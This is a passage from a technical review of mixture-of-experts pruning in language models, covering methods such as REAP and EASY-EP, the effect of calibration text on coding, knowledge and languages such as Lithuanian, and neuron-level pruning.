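When one domain's experts were removed, no other domain fell by more than 2.25 points, and several scores rose slightly. But the targeted abilities mostly survived too, with 86% retained in mathematics, 88% in coding and 74% in science. Dong and colleagues conclude that these experts are critical in their own domain and redundant in the others. The results support the claim of redundancy well, but "critical" is too strong for mathematics, where the model without its mathematics experts still solved two-thirds of the competition problems.

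When they used EASY-EP's scores to pick the experts, mathematics fell even less, from 77.08 to 72.67, and coding fell by only about a point. Science still dropped to 58.23. (The paper prints two of the differences in these tests a point too small, so the figures here are based on the scores.) They attribute the milder damage to EASY-EP's top experts overlapping more across domains, so that fewer count as specific to one domain and fewer are deleted.

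When experts were chosen by EASY-EP's scores, keeping only the best ones for coding left the model with 49% of its score on AIME, a mathematics test, while deleting the experts specific to mathematics left it with 94%. The simplest explanation is that the first method deletes more experts. It always removes 128 per layer here, while the second spares every expert that also scores highly for another domain.

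The size of the cut alone doesn't explain it, though, because the mathematics version also lost 128 experts per layer and did fine. Suppose, as an invented example, that mathematics and coding share 96 of their top 128 experts. Keeping only coding's top 128 then deletes 32 experts that rank highly for mathematics and 96 that rank highly for neither domain. Removing the experts specific to mathematics deletes at most the same 32, so the router can still use the other 96. Those 96 add little while the highly ranked experts are present, but may matter a good deal as substitutes once they are gone.

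If this is right, removing an ability from a model like R1 means deleting the substitutes as well as the specialists, and some of the substitutes will be useful for other things. Pruning to keep does this automatically, since it deletes everything the wanted domain doesn't need. It removes an unwanted ability more thoroughly, but it also removes other abilities unintentionally. A fairer comparison would delete equal numbers of experts in both directions, for instance by removing all 128 of the top mathematics experts and measuring the effect on coding.

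Science is the exception, because it lost the most when its own experts were removed and also lost more than mathematics or coding did when the experts were chosen for another domain. GPQA-Diamond depends heavily on specialist knowledge, whereas competition mathematics depends more on long chains of reasoning from a small stock of facts. Deleting experts may therefore remove stored knowledge more easily than reasoning skill. That would be somewhat encouraging for removing hazardous biology knowledge, although a model that keeps 74% of its science ability is still far from safe in that respect.

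### Is there a shared set of reasoning experts?

Dong and colleagues suggest that off-domain ability survives because pruning for one domain removes some specialized experts but keeps a core used for reasoning in general. Several of their results are consistent with this. The experts kept for different domains overlap more in the early layers than in the middle and later ones, as they would if general processing came first. The combined version did well with the same number of experts as each specialist version. Calibrating on general web text destroyed mathematics and coding ability, while each of the three specialist versions kept about half or more of both. Solving problems in any of these domains apparently uses experts that ordinary web text doesn't.

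Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that every version preserves a single shared core of reasoning. The coding version kept only 49% of its ability in competition mathematics, which is about as pure a test of reasoning as these benchmarks offer. The mathematics version kept 73% of its coding ability, and a shared core would not by itself produce that difference.

Overlap in the calibration text could explain much of the pattern without any general core. R1's answers to physics and chemistry questions contain much algebra and arithmetic, so a science calibration set directly protects mathematical experts. Its answers to programming problems contain less of both. On this view, the science version kept 83% of its mathematical ability because its calibration examples contained mathematics, and the experts it shares with the mathematics version handle algebra rather than reasoning.

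DeepSeek-V3-0324 held up better than R1 under most of the pruning methods. Dong and colleagues suspect that pruning a reasoning model harms its ability to generate long texts even when it keeps its knowledge of the domain. The layer-dropping experiments showed the same weakness. Some of the coding version's failures on AIME may come from losing coherence partway through a long solution, in which case the 49% understates its remaining mathematical ability.

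Researchers could use the scores that Dong and colleagues collected to test directly whether the three domains rely on a shared core of experts. One copy of the model would lose the experts that rank in the top 128 for all three domains, and a second copy would lose an equal number that rank highly in only one. If the first copy fails at everything, including easy problems with short answers, there is a shared core, and no choice of experts to delete will remove reasoning and leave the model able to do a job that requires it. If the first copy fails mainly at problems that involve calculation, the core is narrower and mainly supports calculation.

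None of these versions was trained after pruning, so the scores don't measure how quickly training would restore the lost abilities. That speed matters little for R1, because its full weights are public and anyone with a pruned copy can download the missing experts and put them back. Pruning could limit what outsiders do with a model only if its developer never released the full version.

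## Coding models made by expert pruning, and the knowledge they lose

In October 2025, Lasby and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras and the University of Calgary introduced REAP (Router-weighted Expert Activation Pruning). They used it to delete half the experts from several large models, which then wrote code almost as well as before but did much worse on knowledge questions. This looks like a general model narrowed to coding, and the paper includes the comparison needed to rule out general damage, with a model that lost just as many experts without favouring code.

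### How REAP scores an expert

REAP gives expert j the score

score(j) = average of gⱼ(x) × ‖Eⱼ(x)‖, over the tokens x that the router sends to expert j,

where gⱼ is the gate value and ‖Eⱼ‖ is the size of the expert's output. The aim is to limit the substitution error, the damage from swapping expert j for the next-ranked expert i. Because the newcomer's gate value is no larger than gⱼ, this error is at most gⱼ(‖Eⱼ‖ + ‖Eᵢ‖) for a single token. The replacement differs from token to token, so REAP leaves it out and deletes the experts with the lowest average gⱼ‖Eⱼ‖.

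An example with two hypothetical experts shows how this differs from older rules, which either count how often the router picks an expert or add up the sizes of that expert's outputs (EAN).

| Expert | Tokens served | Gate value | Output size | Count | EAN | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| B | 50 | 0.5 | 4 | 50 | 200 | 2.0 |

Counting and EAN both favour A, while REAP favours B, a specialist that matters a lot to a few tokens. Summing gate value times output size, as EASY-EP does before including its third factor, would score the two equally. In the largest models, using counting to delete half of the experts cut the coding score from 0.636 to 0.010 in Qwen3-Coder-480B and from 0.631 to 0.056 in Kimi-K2.

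REAP does not account for the direction of an expert's output, which can lead to bad choices. *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of three equally weighted experts that output 8, 3 and 10, for an average of 7. REAP would delete the expert that outputs 3, raising the average to 9, while deleting the one that outputs 8 would lower it only to 6.5. The paper's score, also called RAZOR, measures how far each expert's output is from the mixture and accounts for the expert that would replace it. With half its experts removed, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 58.7 over nine tests using RAZOR and 55.7 using REAP, compared with 61.6 for the full model.

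### What the router does with the gap

When pruning has removed an expert the router would have selected, the router uses the next one in its ranking, but the pruning software must set how much weight the remaining experts get. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, found that this weighting can matter as much as which experts are deleted.

Suppose a router gives four experts probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and selects the top two, and expert 1 has been deleted. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite use the raw probabilities as gate values, so expert 2 had a gate value of 0.3 before the deletion. A common method rescales the remaining probabilities as if expert 1 had never existed, which raises expert 2 to 0.5 and brings in expert 3 at 0.33. Without rescaling, their gate values are 0.3 and 0.2. Rescaling lowered these two models' average score on nine multiple-choice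 tests by between 0.8 and 8.5 points. Two other models, whose routers were trained with rescaled gate values, did better with rescaling once half their experts were gone.

A pruned model can score badly because its gate values are on the wrong scale, even if the remaining experts still contain the knowledge. Qwen3's routers were trained with rescaled gate values, as REAP assumes, so this scaling error should not affect the Qwen3 results below.

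### Half the experts, nearly all the code

The table shows three models before and after REAP deleted half their experts, with no retraining. The code score averages two sets of programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in existing software. The multiple-choice score averages eight tests, three of which have only two options, so guessing would score about 0.34. The brackets show the share of the original score that each pruned model kept.

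| Model | Code | SWE-bench | Tool use | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.558 → 0.541 | not tested | not tested | 0.721 → 0.503 (42%) | 0.779 → 0.496 (47%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.636 → 0.619 | 0.540 → 0.522 | 0.690 → 0.674 | 0.750 → 0.692 (86%) | 0.850 → 0.696 (74%) |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.631 → 0.624 | 0.554 → 0.576 | 0.666 → 0.564 | 0.780 → 0.643 (69%) | 0.872 → 0.636 (62%) |

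Coding barely changed in any of the models, but Qwen3-30B lost more than half its above-chance score on the knowledge questions. The two larger models lost less. Their calibration sample was also larger and more varied, with tool calls and records of software agents at work, so it's unclear whether model size or calibration explains the smaller loss. Kimi-K2 still lost more than half its score on multi-turn tool use, which fell from 0.355 to 0.164.

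Lasby and colleagues also report good mathematics and creative-writing scores for Qwen3-30B at this level of pruning (0.857 and 0.718, against 0.887 and 0.811 for the full model). These scores come from separate pruned copies, one calibrated on mathematics and the other on stories, so they don't show how well the coding version does at either task.

An operator who only wants to save memory is better off trying lower-precision weights before pruning. Storing Qwen3-30B's weights in four bits instead of sixteen cut its size to a quarter, and it scored 80.5% on the easier programming set, compared with 81.4% for the full model. Deleting half the experts saved less memory and lowered the score to 78.0%. Pruning helps when the four-bit model is still too large, or when the operator wants a narrower model.

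### Separating lost knowledge from general damage

Lasby and colleagues repeated the removal of half of Qwen3-30B's experts, using C4 web text as the calibration set. The losses in this version are an estimate of the general damage from pruning, and any further loss in the coding version comes from choosing which experts to keep based on code.

| Scoring rule | Calibration text | Code | Multiple choice |
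|---|---|---|---|
| (full model) | | 0.558 | 0.721 |
| REAP | Code | 0.541 (97%) | 0.503 (42%) |
| REAP | Web | 0.217 (39%) | 0.580 (63%) |
| EAN | Code | 0.530 (95%) | 0.493 (40%) |
| EAN | Web | 0.000 after only a 25% cut | 0.667 (86%) |

With REAP, the multiple-choice average fell by 0.218 in the coding version and by 0.141 in the web version, so about two-thirds of the coding version's loss would have happened anyway. On MMLU, the coding version scored 0.496 and the web version 0.517, so more than 90% of the coding version's loss on that test was general damage. On these figures, pruning with REAP mostly caused general damage, from which the coding version's coding ability was protected.

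The EAN results suggest the opposite, because the web version made with EAN kept 86% of its multiple-choice ability with half the experts. Using REAP's web version as the control therefore overestimates the unavoidable damage, since some of its loss came from a poor choice of experts. Measured against the EAN web version, about three-quarters of the coding model's multiple-choice loss came from choosing experts for code. The comparison isolates domain-specific loss only if the control uses the best general-purpose selection available.

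The choice of text also matters when fewer experts are removed. With a quarter of the experts gone, REAP's web version scored 0.736 on MMLU and its coding version 0.673, so this choice accounts for more than half of the coding version's loss. I think the coding models lost some knowledge because they were pruned for code, in addition to the substantial general damage from pruning. Much knowledge remains, since the coding version of Qwen3-30B with half its experts removed still answers about half of MMLU correctly.

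### Ranking answers and writing them

Test format confounds the comparison, because only the coding tests require a model to generate text, and calibrating on web text seems to damage all kinds of text generation. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) deleted a quarter of OLMoE's experts, using the web-text dataset C4 for calibration. With the best-ranked of seven rules for scoring experts, results fell from 0.341 to 0.009 on programming problems, from 0.682 to 0.208 on school mathematics, and from 0.444 to 0.260 on creative writing. The multiple-choice average fell only from 0.653 to 0.594.

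C4 is ordinary prose, while the coding sample consisted of instructions and answers in chat format. The web versions have probably lost some of their general ability to follow instructions, so their zeros on coding tests exaggerate how much programming knowledge they lost.

Still, the calibration text affects which experts survive. Ali and colleagues found that changing its domain altered the set of deleted experts four to nine times as much as drawing a new sample of general text did. When they calibrated OLMoE on school mathematics problems and deleted half its experts, it scored 44.3% on GSM8K, compared with 45.5% for the full model.

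Mathematics is a fairer comparison than web text for calibration on code. In *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), which introduces the MoE-XBench benchmark, Benazir, Chen and colleagues used REAP to delete 30% of the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They varied only the calibration text and stored all the pruned models at four-bit precision.

| Calibration text | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | Hard mathematics | MMLU variant |
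|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.281 | 0.524 | 0.297 | 0.827 |
| Code | 0.665 | 0.516 | 0.557 | 0.796 |
| Mathematics | 0.720 | 0.264 | 0.560 | 0.804 |
| REAP's standard mixture | 0.713 | 0.148 | 0.539 | 0.811 |

The MMLU scores differ by only three points, so at this depth choosing code over web text removed little extra knowledge. HumanEval and MBPP both require short Python functions, yet the web version did worst on HumanEval and best on MBPP, and the standard mixture, which includes code, did worst on MBPP. Because the tests are so similar, this pattern probably doesn't reflect a lost ability to write Python. A more likely cause is the form of the answers, such as extra text around the code or a failure to stop, but confirming this would require reading the outputs.

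The calibration text may barely affect multiple-choice scores when the cuts are mild. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a different method, searching for the set of experts that best reproduces each layer's original output. Calibrating on competition mathematics gave 0.408 on a mathematics test and 0.585 on MMLU, while calibrating on C4 gave 0.389 and 0.617. English calibration text also worked about as well as text in the language being tested, until the cuts became deep. But every pruned version beat the full model, which scored 0.365 on the mathematics test and 0.563 on MMLU. Deleting experts is unlikely to add knowledge, so these scores probably also reflect how the models answered.

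### A coding model tested on general conversation

In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) measured coding ability and general ability in the same way. Jha calibrated REAP on a sample that was 70% code and related agent work and 30% general conversation, then pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to several sizes. The table gives perplexity on code and on general conversation, followed by scores on two sets of Python problems.

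| Experts kept | Perplexity, code | Perplexity, general | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.38 | 5.20 | 0.890 | 0.772 |
| 75% | 5.42 | 5.80 | 0.890 | 0.759 |
| 50% | 5.49 | 12.00 | 0.896 | 0.728 |
| 37.5% | 5.89 | 30.99 | 0.860 | 0.733 |
| 25% | 5.45 | 30.92 | 0.787 | 0.659 |

At the 50% cut, perplexity rose by 2% on code and 131% on general conversation. The typical probability of the correct token in conversation fell from about 19% to 8%. Uniform damage could not produce such a gap, so this is good evidence that pruning narrowed the model. The gap appeared even though nearly a third of the calibration text was general, but it doesn't show which abilities suffered. Jha also warns against relying on perplexity, because one pruned model had better perplexity than the original but scored 58 points lower at writing code.

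Pruning also damaged coding somewhat, with a statistically significant drop of 4.5 points on MBPP+ at the 50% cut. On a second model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, REAP did 12.8 points worse than a rule based on the total gate value each expert receives, although REAP had been the better rule on Qwen.

Jha also tried to isolate coding more sharply by ranking experts on the ratio of their importance for code to their importance for general text, much as Pochinkov and Schoots had scored neurons. The coding models got worse as the ranking gave more weight to this ratio and less to the size of an expert's contribution. A good coding model evidently needs experts that are just as useful for ordinary conversation, which limits how narrow this kind of pruning can make it.

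Pruning also seems to remove factual knowledge easily when the calibration sample is broader. Song and Zheng calibrated on seven domains, including mathematics, code, instruction-following and tool use. When they used REAP to halve the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the HumanEval+ score fell from 91.5 to 88.4 and the competition mathematics score from 76.3 to 71.7, but the score on a test of graduate-level knowledge across 285 disciplines fell from 62.8 to 46.3. Facts about hundreds of subjects are probably spread over many experts that a modest calibration sample rarely activates. If so, heavy expert pruning removes obscure knowledge whichever domain it targets, which helps to remove rare hazardous facts but makes it harder to attribute their loss to the choice of domain.

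### Retraining only the router

Some of the damage comes from how the router uses the remaining experts. Hyeon and Do (2026), in *Is Retraining-Free Enough?*, point out that deleting experts in one layer changes the input to every later layer. The later routers then assign different gate values, even to tokens whose experts were all kept. In Qwen3-30B, the eight experts selected for each token matched the original selection less closely in deeper layers.

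Their remedy, Router KD, trains only the routers. The pruned model learns to match the original model's next-token probabilities on a sample of unlabelled text. This consistently recovered some performance, and more in Qwen3-30B, which has many small experts, than in Mixtral, which has a few large ones.

The routers are a tiny fraction of the weights and could hardly store a subject's facts. If retraining only the routers on history text restored a coding model's history score, most of that knowledge must have survived in the remaining experts. This test would take little compute and would help show whether a low score reflects missing knowledge or poor routing. Hyeon and Do retrained routers to repair general performance, so the test still needs to be done.

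### Changes in behaviour

Pruning can also change how a model behaves even when its test scores hold up. Song and Zheng compared answers to programming problems from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before and after REAP removed half of its experts. The median answer length grew from about 2,430 to 3,940 tokens. The share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.0% to 24.2%, though few of those were repetitive loops.

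They also warn that removing experts can change safety-related responses without changing average task performance, and they recommend separate safety tests before anyone deploys a pruned model. They add that matching the original model's predictions on safety-related text does not show that a pruned model is safe.

Expert pruning could make a coding model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A calibration set of programming problems contains few such requests, so any experts that help the model refuse them may score low and be deleted. The pruned model could lose some chemistry knowledge but refuse fewer dangerous questions about what remains. Lasby and colleagues tested coding, tool use, mathematics, writing and multiple-choice questions, but not refusals.

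## Removing languages from multilingual models

Languages are easier to tell apart than domains such as coding, science and general knowledge. Researchers can also translate the same test questions into each language, so a gap between two scores is less likely to come from one test being harder. If pruning can remove one domain and leave the rest intact, the effect should be easiest to see with languages.

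### A translation model with a fifth of its experts

NLLB-200 is Meta's translation model for 202 languages. Its encoder reads the source sentence and its decoder writes the translation. Six layers in each half have 128 experts apiece, 1,536 in total, and the router picks two per token. In *Memory-efficient NLLB-200*, Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina (2022) scored each expert by

importance = a × exp(c),

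where a is the share of tokens for which the router ranks the expert first, and c is its average gate value on those tokens. An expert that ranks first for 4% of tokens with an average gate value of 0.5 scores 0.066. It beats one that ranks first for 5% of tokens with a gate value of 0.2, which scores 0.061.

"Memory-efficient NLLB-200" scores encoder experts separately for each source language and decoder experts for each target language. To translate Urdu into French, an operator loads the encoder experts chosen for Urdu and the decoder experts chosen for French. Keeping 36 experts in each encoder layer and 12 in each decoder layer removes about 80% of the experts, and the model then fits on one graphics card instead of four. The pruned model was not retrained, and its average score across all 40,602 translation directions fell from 35.7 to 35.5 on chrF++, which measures overlap with a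 human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

The language-specific experts were mostly in the decoder. Koishekenov and colleagues kept a quarter of the experts for each of several language pairs and compared the sets. They measured overlap as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Decoder sets overlapped by 55 to 87% for the same target language and by 13 to 39% for different target languages. Sets of this size chosen at random would overlap by about 14%. Encoder sets for different source languages overlapped by 33 to 48%, so the encoder relied more on experts shared across languages than the decoder did. Related languages, such as Portuguese, Asturian and French, tended to use similar decoder experts.

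The low overlap suggests that a model with only the French decoder experts would write poor Korean, but nobody tested a language outside the selection. The nearest test used one set of experts, chosen from average scores, for every language. On a sample of 53 languages, the average was 35.3, compared with 36.6 for language-specific sets. Translation between languages with plenty of training data fell most, from 45.4 to 43.2, while translation between the rarest languages hardly changed.

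### English calibration and Lithuanian

General language models are a harder case because they are not designed around translation and engineers usually calibrate the pruning in English. In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) used REAP to remove 25% or 50% of the experts in every layer of Qwen3-30B, Qwen3.6-35B, Gemma 4 26B and GLM-4.7-Flash. The calibration text was English, Lithuanian or an even mix, and came from either Wikipedia or the proceedings of the European Parliament, which exist in both languages.

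The 48 pruned models were each tested on Belebele, a reading test with the same 900 four-option questions in both languages. They also translated 1,012 sentences in each direction and predicted the text of unseen Wikipedia articles.

Removing a quarter of the experts after calibrating on English lowered reading accuracy by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 points in Lithuanian. The worst case was Qwen3-30B calibrated on English parliamentary proceedings. Its English accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.3%, and its Lithuanian accuracy fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, no better than guessing. Calibrating the same model on English Wikipedia left its Lithuanian accuracy at 67.4%, a retained share of 65%. Rasymas and Kvedaras suggest that names and other foreign material in Wikipedia may keep some of the necessary experts in use, but they did not test this.

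Lithuanian calibration text prevented most of the damage. Averaged over both pruning levels, calibrating on Lithuanian text instead of English raised Lithuanian reading accuracy by 25.5 points, and the even mix raised it by 22.5. English accuracy was also 2.5 points higher on average with Lithuanian calibration than with English. The next table shows how much prediction error on Wikipedia rose.

| Experts removed | Calibration | Error on English | Error on Lithuanian |
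|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | English | +5.2% | +55.2% |
| 25% | Lithuanian | +5.6% | +3.2% |
| 50% | English | +17.6% | +134.3% |
| 50% | Lithuanian | +22.1% | +14.0% |

Pruning for English removes a lot of Lithuanian ability, but pruning for Lithuanian leaves almost as much English ability as pruning for English does. So an operator could not make a model that works only in Lithuanian by pruning to these depths.

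Even with Lithuanian calibration text, three of the models lost 6 to 15 points of Lithuanian reading accuracy when half their experts were removed. Gemma 4 fell to chance regardless of the calibration text.

### Seven common languages and a translation specialist

Rasymas and Kvedaras contrast their result with two studies in which calibration carried over well between languages. One, by Salim and colleagues, tested gpt-oss-20b in seven widely used languages: English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. Calibrating on English worked well until the pruning became deep. Calibrating on broad English web text preserved the other languages slightly better than calibrating on English exam questions.

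In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) pruned gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B to keep only what is needed for translation. They ran the models on translation tasks and kept the experts with the highest average gate value, counting the value as zero whenever the router did not pick the expert. They also kept more experts in layers where other languages are routed differently from English, mostly the first and last layers.

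They chose the experts using German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, then tested Russian, Spanish and Mandarin as well. The table gives gpt-oss-20b's average quality on German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and a failed output counts as 0.

| Experts removed | Retraining | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0.926 | 0.958 |
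| 50% | none | 0.909 | 0.951 |
| 69% | none | 0.819 | 0.899 |
| 75% | 10,000 translations | 0.869 | 0.936 |
| 87.5% | 10,000 translations | 0.812 | 0.930 |

The unpruned model wrote the translations used for retraining. With 75% of its experts removed, the retrained model scored about 0.04 below the original on average, although the paper's abstract describes it as recovering baseline performance. At 87.5%, each layer has only four experts left, the same number the model uses for every token, so the router no longer selects among them. Before retraining, this model failed on every input.

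Russian, Spanish and Mandarin survived about as well as the languages used to choose the experts, probably because different languages rely on many of the same experts. With 75% of the experts removed, the sets chosen for any two of the four original languages overlapped by 74% on average, compared with 16% for random sets. This is far more overlap than in NLLB-200's decoder. Martin and colleagues suggest that the shared experts include those the model uses in any language to follow instructions, format its output and stop at the right point.

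Martin and colleagues tested nothing except translation, so it is unknown how much chemistry or programming these specialists still have.

### Why rare languages are lost

Together, the studies suggest that widely used languages share experts and survive when pruning targets one of them, while rarer languages depend on a few experts that other languages seldom use. Lithuanian, for example, makes up 0.17% of a recent large web crawl, compared with 42.6% for English.

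Rasymas and Kvedaras found signs of this in how the unpruned models route text. In the last layers, the eight most-used experts accounted for 55 to 72% of selections for Lithuanian, but only 19 to 39% for English. English calibration removed some of the experts most used for Lithuanian. An expert important for Lithuanian may receive few English tokens, or get little weight from the router on those it does receive, so REAP gives it a low score. English uses many experts, including some that Lithuanian also uses, and Lithuanian calibration protects those.

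Two pruned models can differ in ability because of a few experts, so the number of experts they share is a poor guide to whether they have the same abilities. At the 25% cut, the sets of experts kept under English and Lithuanian calibration overlapped by 90 to 94%, so in a layer that keeps 96, only about six to ten differ. But the experts removed under English calibration had accounted for 20.2% of expert selections on Lithuanian text and 13.6% on English text. In three of the four models, switching the calibration text between Wikipedia and parliamentary text changed which experts were kept at least as much as switching languages did, but affected quality far less.

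This explanation rests on a correlation and doesn't fit every model. Qwen3-30B had the worst collapse, although it lost only slightly more of its Lithuanian routing than of its English routing. The contrast between common and rare languages also comes partly from comparing studies that used different models, tests and scoring methods. None of these studies tested a pruned gpt-oss-20b in Lithuanian.

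Comparisons within a single study are more convincing. When Martin and colleagues removed 75% of the experts and retrained separately for each language, scores for translation from English ended 0.017 below the original model's for German, 0.079 below for Bengali and 0.102 below for Egyptian Arabic. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, found a larger difference between languages in a dense model. After they removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B using English calibration text, its accuracy on questions about short passages fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

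Using a single expert set in NLLB-200 had the opposite effect, hurting common languages most. One difference is that Koishekenov and colleagues averaged their scores over all the language pairs, which gave common languages no more weight than rare ones. Rare languages may therefore be easy to lose when the calibration text leaves them out, rather than fragile in themselves.

### Understanding a language and writing it

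Pruning often damages a model's ability to write a language more than its ability to read it. In the Lithuanian study, removing a quarter of the experts with English calibration lowered the models' scores from about 50 to 28 chrF++ when translating into Lithuanian, and from about 59 to 49 when translating out of it. In the translations into Lithuanian that the models finished, about a third of the words looked Lithuanian but appeared in no reference translation and no output of the unpruned models. One model wrote "aiščiai" for "aiškiai" (clearly). When half the experts were removed, 59% of the outputs contained more English than Lithuanian.

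Reading comprehension, measured by Belebele, also got worse. Some of the drop may come from failing to answer properly, because models that collapsed on the test chose a single letter, usually A, for most answers. But much of the lost comprehension was real, because Lithuanian calibration improved translation into English by an average of 18 chrF++ across both pruning levels, and that task requires the model to read Lithuanian but not write it.

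In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) separated the ability to solve problems from the ability to write in a given language by targeting one language at a time in Qwen3-30B. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than a set share of the expert's use. They stopped the router from choosing those experts, which should affect the output much as deletion would, and gave the model school mathematics problems in the same language. The table shows the percentages of answers that were correct and that were written in the right language.

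| Language | Correct, full model | Correct, early experts blocked | Correct, late experts blocked | Right language, full model | Right language, late experts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 20.4 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 12.4 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| Spanish | 92.8 | 92.4 | 91.2 | 95.6 | 90.4 |
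| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

Blocking experts in the early layers made the model misread problems in Swahili and Bengali. Blocking experts in the late layers hardly affected its mathematics in French and German, but it stopped answering in those languages. Blocking experts exclusive to one language had little effect on the others, and in the middle layers it had little effect on any language except Swahili, which lost seven points. Languages are evidently easier to target than most subjects, even in a model that wasn't trained to make them removable. Researchers built a different, small model specifically so that they could delete its Spanish.

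The model in the French test almost never wrote French after pruning, but it still understood French problems and solved 88% of them. Testing only which language it writes would therefore overstate how much French it had lost. Dense models can behave similarly. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that when researchers switched off certain neurons in Llama-3-8B, the model mostly produced gibberish but sometimes answered the question coherently in another language. Removing a model's ability to write French would not be enough to stop it from acting on requests in French.

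Even lost writing ability may be partly recoverable without training. Wen and colleagues took questions that the full Qwen3-8B could answer both in its own words and from a list. The pruned model could still pick the correct answer from a list but could no longer write it for 39% of these questions in Swahili and 12% in English. In these cases, the first token of the correct answer typically still ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the gap between the full and pruned models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5, though the example may have helped partly by showing the expected answer format.

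Bengali and Telugu recovered less. When Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question the pruned model had got wrong, at least one was correct for 59% of the Swahili questions but only 12% of those in Bengali and Telugu. Smaller Qwen models also lost the ability to pick the right answer from a list, which suggests that pruning removed more of the ability itself. The same drop in a written test can therefore reflect a deep loss in one language or model, while in another the model just ranks the correct answer a few places lower.

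## Deleting neurons inside experts instead of whole experts

Each expert in Qwen3-30B contains 768 neurons, which may be used for different subjects. If a domain depends on a few neurons in each of many experts, deleting individual neurons should separate that domain from others more precisely than deleting whole experts.

### Scoring the neurons in an expert

An expert turns a token's list of numbers, x, into its output in two steps:

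a = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), then E(x) = W_down a.

W_gate, W_up and W_down are tables of weights, σ is a simple function applied to each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies two lists position by position. Each position in the list a is a neuron, also called an intermediate dimension of the expert. Neuron j has one row in W_gate and one in W_up, which determine how strongly it responds to the token, and one column in W_down, which determines what it adds to the output. Deleting the neuron means deleting both rows and the column.

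He, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is MoE*, ranked these neurons by Fisher importance, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in a neuron's weights. The score of neuron j in expert i is

s(i, j) = average over the calibration examples of (1/d) × Σ (∂L/∂θ)²,

where the sum covers every weight θ in the neuron's three lists, ∂L/∂θ is the slope of the prediction error with respect to that weight, and d is the length of x. Squaring stops opposite slopes from cancelling out. If a weight's slope is 0.2 on one example and −0.2 on another, the average slope is zero but the average square is 0.04. The scores that Michaud and colleagues used on their toy networks could miss such a weight. The Fisher score ignores the size of the weight itself, though, so it can rank a weight highly even when the weight is already close to zero and deleting it would change little.

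Deleting individual neurons can preserve more of the total importance score than deleting a whole expert. Suppose expert A has neurons with importance scores of 9, 1, 1 and 1, and expert B has neurons with scores of 5, 4, 1 and 1. Deleting expert B, which has the lower total, removes 11 of the 23 points. Deleting the four lowest-scoring neurons across both experts removes the same number of neurons but only 4 points.

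He et al. found this kind of gap in Qwen1.5-MoE, a model with 14 billion weights and 60 experts per layer. They calibrated on 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K training set. The full model scored 35.9% on the test set. It scored 18.0% when they deleted half the experts by Fisher importance, and 35.0% when they instead deleted half the neurons in every expert.

The advantage was much smaller in newer models, which have more experts with fewer neurons each. Across six tests, mostly of hard mathematics, Qwen3-30B averaged 63.5 after neuron pruning and 60.6 after expert pruning. Qwen3.5-35B averaged 75.8 and 75.2. The full models scored lower, at 51.3 and 70.8 respectively, but they often failed to finish, so the scores partly reflect whether a model finished its reasoning. Still, neuron pruning should have less advantage over expert pruning when each expert has fewer neurons.

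### Twelve neurons and school mathematics

He and colleagues also did the reverse, setting to zero the 12 neurons with the highest scores on GSM8K problems. The paper's main text gives the number of neurons in the model's experts as 1.35 million, but an appendix gives 2.03 million, which matches 24 layers of 60 experts with 1,408 neurons each.

| Test | Full model | 12 neurons zeroed | Retained share |
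|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.9 | 0.8 | 2% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 1.1 | 8% |
| HumanEval (code) | 32.6 | 4.3 | 13% |
| MBPP (code) | 24.6 | 17.0 | 69% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 59.3 | 53.4 | 83% |
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 59.3 | 57.4 | 94% |
| CMMLU (knowledge, in Chinese) | 60.7 | 59.3 | 96% |

The model lost almost all of its mathematical ability but still averaged about 57% on the three knowledge tests. The paper's analysis suggests an explanation involving attention, although these scores alone make it seem that the model stores its mathematical ability in a dozen neurons that an operator could delete.

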